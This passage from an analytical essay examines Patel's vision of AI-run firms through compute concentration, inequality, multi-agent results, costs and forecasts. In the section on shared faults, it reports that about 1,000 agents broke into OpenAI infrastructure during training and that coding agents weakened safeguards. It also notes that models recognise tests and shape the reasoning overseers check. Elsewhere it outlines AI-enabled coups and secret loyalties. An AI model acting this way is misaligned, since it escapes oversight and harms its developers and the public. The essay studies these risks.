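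One reader of the Cosmos Institute article accepted that total planning would fail but thought the economy could still become far more centralised than it is today. That seems right, because Hayek's argument is a reason to keep a market test somewhere, and a few enormous firms selling to the public would still face one.

### Two laboratories

The concentration that worries Patel most has appeared among the companies that develop AI models. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (August 2026), he interviewed Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each started the year with 2 gigawatts of computing or less and would end it with more than 5. Together they were taking about 30% of the computing added in 2026, and he expected them to take 40% to 50% in 2027. New chips do much more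 work per watt, so by the end of 2028 the two companies could control most of the world's usable computing.

They can do this because they earn more from each chip. A megawatt of computing cost roughly $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it could outbid nearly anyone. Patel also said that developers spread the cost of training across billions of sessions, and that a widely used model may eventually learn more from its users than a rival with fewer. If recent trends continued, he said, OpenAI's computing could support the equivalent of 10 million AI workers in 2026, 100 million in 2027 and a billion in 2028. He did not think these AIs could yet do whole jobs.

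In January 2025 Patel called a single dominant firm "not inevitable". By August 2026 he found it very hard to see how the world would avoid having to choose one source of centralisation, whether a company or a government.

The two men discussed several things that might prevent this. Computing would become more expensive as the laboratories bought more of it, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell. Anyone can rent chips, download a free Chinese model and make money by running it. Governments could stop the laboratories from releasing their best models, which would reduce their revenue. Dwarkesh Patel worried that such a rule might backfire if the laboratories kept improving the models in private, though Dylan Patel expected governments to restrict private use too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list gentler measures, including merger control and rules that let customers take their data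 elsewhere.

Dylan Patel was hopeful mainly because customers still received most of the value. A trading firm, for example, might make several times what it paid Anthropic for a model. But he conceded that a laboratory would stop selling computing if it could earn more by using it. This is the make-or-buy decision from the seller's side, and a laboratory that kept its computing might become a giant AI firm more directly than Google would by replacing its managers. Even if the laboratories keep selling, Chatterji and colleagues note that a small group of suppliers could raise costs and reduce profits for every firm that depends on them.

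### Owners and staff

Large firms and concentrated wealth are separate problems, because one giant company could have millions of shareholders and a few families could own thousands of small companies. In December 2025, Patel and the economist Philip Trammell wrote about ownership in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which revisits Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn better returns.

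They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital needs labour. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it, so accumulating capital tends to raise wages. Full automation would remove this check on inequality, because capital would no longer need labour. In his summary, Patel predicts ever-increasing inequality and offers no obvious solution. A reader had asked who would buy the output, and one answer in the summary is the people who own the machines.

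Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines the claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. The crucial assumption here is full automation. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that production may come to depend most on whatever AI does worst, and that if people can still do that work, their wages need not vanish.

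Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. They note that even dictators currently depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. An AI workforce loyal only to the person at the top would remove that check. They also worry that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to attempt this, and do not regard established democracies as safe.

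This is closely relevant to Patel's essay, though it is not a reply. Managers who never pursue their own aims would solve the principal-agent problem, but they would also never resign in protest or warn a regulator. If the AIs were not obedient, the power might pass to them instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

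Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced models with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be harder if two companies controlled most of the world's computing.

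## 2025 and 2026: what working AI agents have shown

Patel's essay assumes AIs that can do nearly any job, and nobody has built one yet. Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) that current systems were still "worse than humans at almost everything." But companies now run thousands of copies of one model on a single task, and researchers have begun to measure what those copies achieve, what they cost and how well they work together.

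### Ten thousand copies on one problem

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of AI agents, language models that can use tools and act on their own, to work on some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort took about 130 billion tokens of output and 2.7 million messages between agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form a computer could check.

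This is a good example of Patel's point about copying. When a better-trained version of the model became available during the work, OpenAI switched its agents to it, whereas a human organisation can't retrain 10,000 people in the middle of a week.

OpenAI's project looks less like a company run by a single mind. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens (very roughly 36,000 words) for every message they sent, so they seem to have done most of their thinking separately. People also did much of the work that Patel gives to mega-Sundar. OpenAI's researchers picked the problems and told some groups to look for a proof and others for a disproof. They also gave the agents an easier question about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents answered in about 50 hours. The researchers then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them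 the solution to the easier question. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

Noam Brown, who researches agent teams at OpenAI, explained their purpose in Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026). Models usually do better when they think for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so OpenAI splits the thinking among many agents. This is less efficient, because no agent has the whole context, but it is much faster. A single agent working at the pace of the Navier–Stokes agents would have needed about a century to produce as much text as they did together.

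Brown credited the success mainly to a very strong general model and said that using many agents contributed 10% at most, according to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese account of the interview. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quoted in January 2025, Patel had written that AIs' collective advantages "have nothing to do with raw IQ." On this problem, raw ability seems to have mattered more than the number of agents. But the 10% is only Brown's impression, and he told Patel that there was no very good science on teams of this size. The credit is also hard to divide neatly because a single agent, however able, would still have been working on the problem a century later.

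*OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品* (林, 2026) reports that OpenAI began selling agent teams on 29 September. A company that rents such a team gets no lasting advantage over a competitor that can rent the same one. Patel expected this when he wrote that a skilled workforce would stop protecting companies from their rivals.

### When one agent does better than a team

Mathematics suits large teams of agents because they can try many approaches at once and a computer can check the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, first as single agents and then in four kinds of team. In the simplest kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator directed the agents; in the third, they discussed the work as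 equals; and the fourth combined the two. Every team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent.

| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office work | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

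The percentages are relative to the single agent's average score. On the sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands to operate a computer, separate agents gained 2% and coordinated agents lost 19%.

Financial questions are easy to divide, since one agent can go through regulatory filings while others follow different leads, but the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A coordinated team had one agent handle the recipe, a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the only necessary work. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

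Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. Coordinators helped contain mistakes. Errors, measured by the extra work that coordination failures caused, grew about 17-fold when agents worked separately and about fourfold under a coordinator. Final results suffered much less, with teams failing 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

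Each team consisted of copies of one model, so the results bear directly on Patel's claim that an AI could coordinate with itself with very little overhead. Despite their identical training, the copies had to compress what they knew into messages, and important details got lost. One of Patel's readers had predicted that a firm with a fixed amount of computing power would often prefer one agent to two, and this prediction held for several of the tasks.

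The results have two limitations. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best. Keeping the budget fixed also removes the main reason for using a team, which is to use far more computing than one agent could in the time available.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a much lower limit than 10,000 for teams that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book about software projects, which argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. The parts of an application have to fit together, so each new agent probably gives the others more to keep track of, whereas most failed attempts at a proof can be thrown away. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents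 working in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do.

### What the copies cost

Patel wrote that another Jeff Dean would cost "pennies". OpenAI put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If that means $2 million to $9 million, each of the 10,000 agents cost $200 to $900, or about $2 to $10 an hour. That is very cheap for work on a problem that had been open for about 90 years, but it is closer to a wage than to pennies.

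Ordinary research with AI is expensive. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using over $600 of AI a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A second OpenAI report, published in November under the same title and summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), put the median for October at $2,400 a day, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. According to the same report, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day.

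These are the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above its own costs, and they often cover several agents at once. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated how quickly the total was growing. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so the rapid rise reflects much heavier use as well as more expensive models.

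The researchers seem to think the agents are worth having. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents.

The agents' success rate depends heavily on the task. Without human help, they completed an estimated 79% of requests to monitor training runs between August and mid-October, but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs models for users. They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the agents may have improved by more or less than these figures suggest.

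A company without people would have to link many such tasks together. If a project needs five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, and nobody corrects failures, the project succeeds about 2% of the time. At 79% per task, it succeeds about 31% of the time. If something can reliably detect each failure, the agents can try again, and they would need a little over two attempts per task on average at a 46% success rate. Reliable checking may therefore help a fully automated firm more than modestly better agents would.

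At OpenAI, people still do most of that checking and nearly all of the management. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. This is closer to Branwen's prediction that companies would automate from the bottom than to a company with an AI in charge. Patel's most ambitious claims, which concern the chief executive, therefore have the least evidence for or against them.

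### Learning on the job

Copying an experienced worker is valuable because the copy keeps the experience. In June 2025, five months after the essay, Patel argued that the models of the time could not gain experience the way people do. People become useful at work by practising, noticing their mistakes and picking up many small improvements that they never write down. A model can learn a lot during one session, but its weights don't change afterwards, so it starts the next session without what it learned.

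This undermines one of the essay's main examples. Google could make a million copies of a model that writes excellent code, but the copies, like new employees, would lack the tacit knowledge that Jeff Dean gained from decades at the company.

Patel still argued that copies of an AI working in different jobs could merge what they had learned if developers solved continual learning, which is an AI's ability to keep learning from its work after its training has ended. One system might then gain experience of nearly every occupation at once. But nobody had yet built this ability, which he had more or less taken for granted in the essay.

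An early trial shows why this matters in business. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. It sold metal cubes at a loss and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of drinks worth about $15. Customers talked it into discounts, which it announced it would stop giving but resumed within days. A human shopkeeper might also be talked into discounts, but would probably remember having decided to stop.

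Newer models did better. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had few money-losing weeks. Anthropic had also given it an AI chief executive, which reduced the number of discounts but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Better tools and procedures seem to have helped more than the AI chief executive did.

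The closest thing to merging in the Navier–Stokes work was much simpler than what Patel imagined. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and put them into new instructions for the others. The group that found the solution had received this guidance. This is the first of Patel's three methods, in which copies write summaries. It evidently works well in mathematics, where a person or an AI can write down a useful insight in full, but it is much less clear that a summary could convey how to calm an angry customer. OpenAI also introduced an improved model partway through, but that model came from its continuing programme of training, not from merging what the agents had learned that week.

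### Copies that share a fault

In their April 2025 conversation, Erdil suggested that training AIs to have the right preferences might end the principal-agent problem, and Patel replied that bandwidth was a bigger difficulty. Fifteen months later, OpenAI had a serious problem with its agents' preferences. About 1,000 agents had coordinated on their own during training and broken into some of the company's infrastructure, as Brown confirmed in the interview that 许 summarises.

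Bandwidth did not prevent this and may have made it worse, because agents that communicate easily can also cooperate on something their employer does not want. 许 reports that Brown blamed the agents' values rather than their use in teams. In his view, agents that are good at cooperating can pursue either the right goal or a badly chosen reward. This is the principal-agent problem again, between the owners and the whole workforce.

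Such a problem takes a lot of time and work to deal with, even when the company notices it. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and for two weeks it paused one form of training on the latest models it planned to release. Its researchers did 77% more safety and alignment work in September than in January, partly because of the incident. In October, OpenAI also reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. Coase and his successors would count all of this among the costs of running a firm.

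Hadfield and Koh's point that copies' errors do not average out also applies to ordinary incompetence. Suppose an AI completes 25% of tasks of a certain kind, and a manager gives each task to ten copies in the hope that one will succeed. Whether this helps depends on why the copies fail.

| Reason for failure | Chance that all ten copies fail |
|---|---|
| Bad luck, different for each copy | 0.75^10, or about 6% |
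| The model cannot do three-quarters of these tasks at all | 75% |

Real failures will usually fall between these. A copy reviewing another copy's work may miss a mistake for the same reason the other copy made it. An AI firm could use several models, as a company might use an outside auditor, but it would then lose some of the easy coordination that Patel expects from identical workers.

Exact copying should at least make workers easier to vet. Shulman had proposed testing one copy's loyalty exhaustively and then trusting all the others, which makes sense if the copy behaves the same way at work as in the test. Brown warned that models are getting better at recognising tests and at controlling the written reasoning that researchers check for signs of bad intentions. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass, and all its copies would then be wrongly trusted.

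### A shorter forecast

Patel has become much more confident that very capable AIs are coming soon. Early in 2026, he would have guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AIs would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought this could plausibly happen in 2027.

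Patel's argument starts from the recent results in mathematics. AIs are very good at well-defined problems whose answers are easy to check, and he thinks much of AI research is like this, because a developer can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient. He expects AIs to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. They would then make many years of progress in one, and their discoveries would also improve AI at other kinds of work. Patel also cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI.

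One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel answered that researchers already have several, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Brown raised the more practical difficulty that experiments take time and many must wait for the results of earlier ones. He thought even a threefold speedup in research would be enormous, though he did not rule out a tenfold one.

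Patel's collaborator Erdil remains more cautious. In April 2025 he told Patel that AIs able to do everything a remote worker does might arrive around 2045. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by November 2026 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance to a rapid acceleration that would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. In 2025, Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI finished a newly released video game with no guides to learn from. Erdil now expects AIs to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, during 2027.

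These forecasts contain little about how an AI firm would be organised. Patel's new argument is mainly about how capable each AI will become, whereas in the essay he stressed what many AIs of human ability could do together. He also accepts that current systems are narrow. In November he said that GPT-6 can solve famous problems in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor." No computer can check whether a cut is funny or whether an interview drags in the middle, and a good editor learns to judge those things over months of working with the same person.
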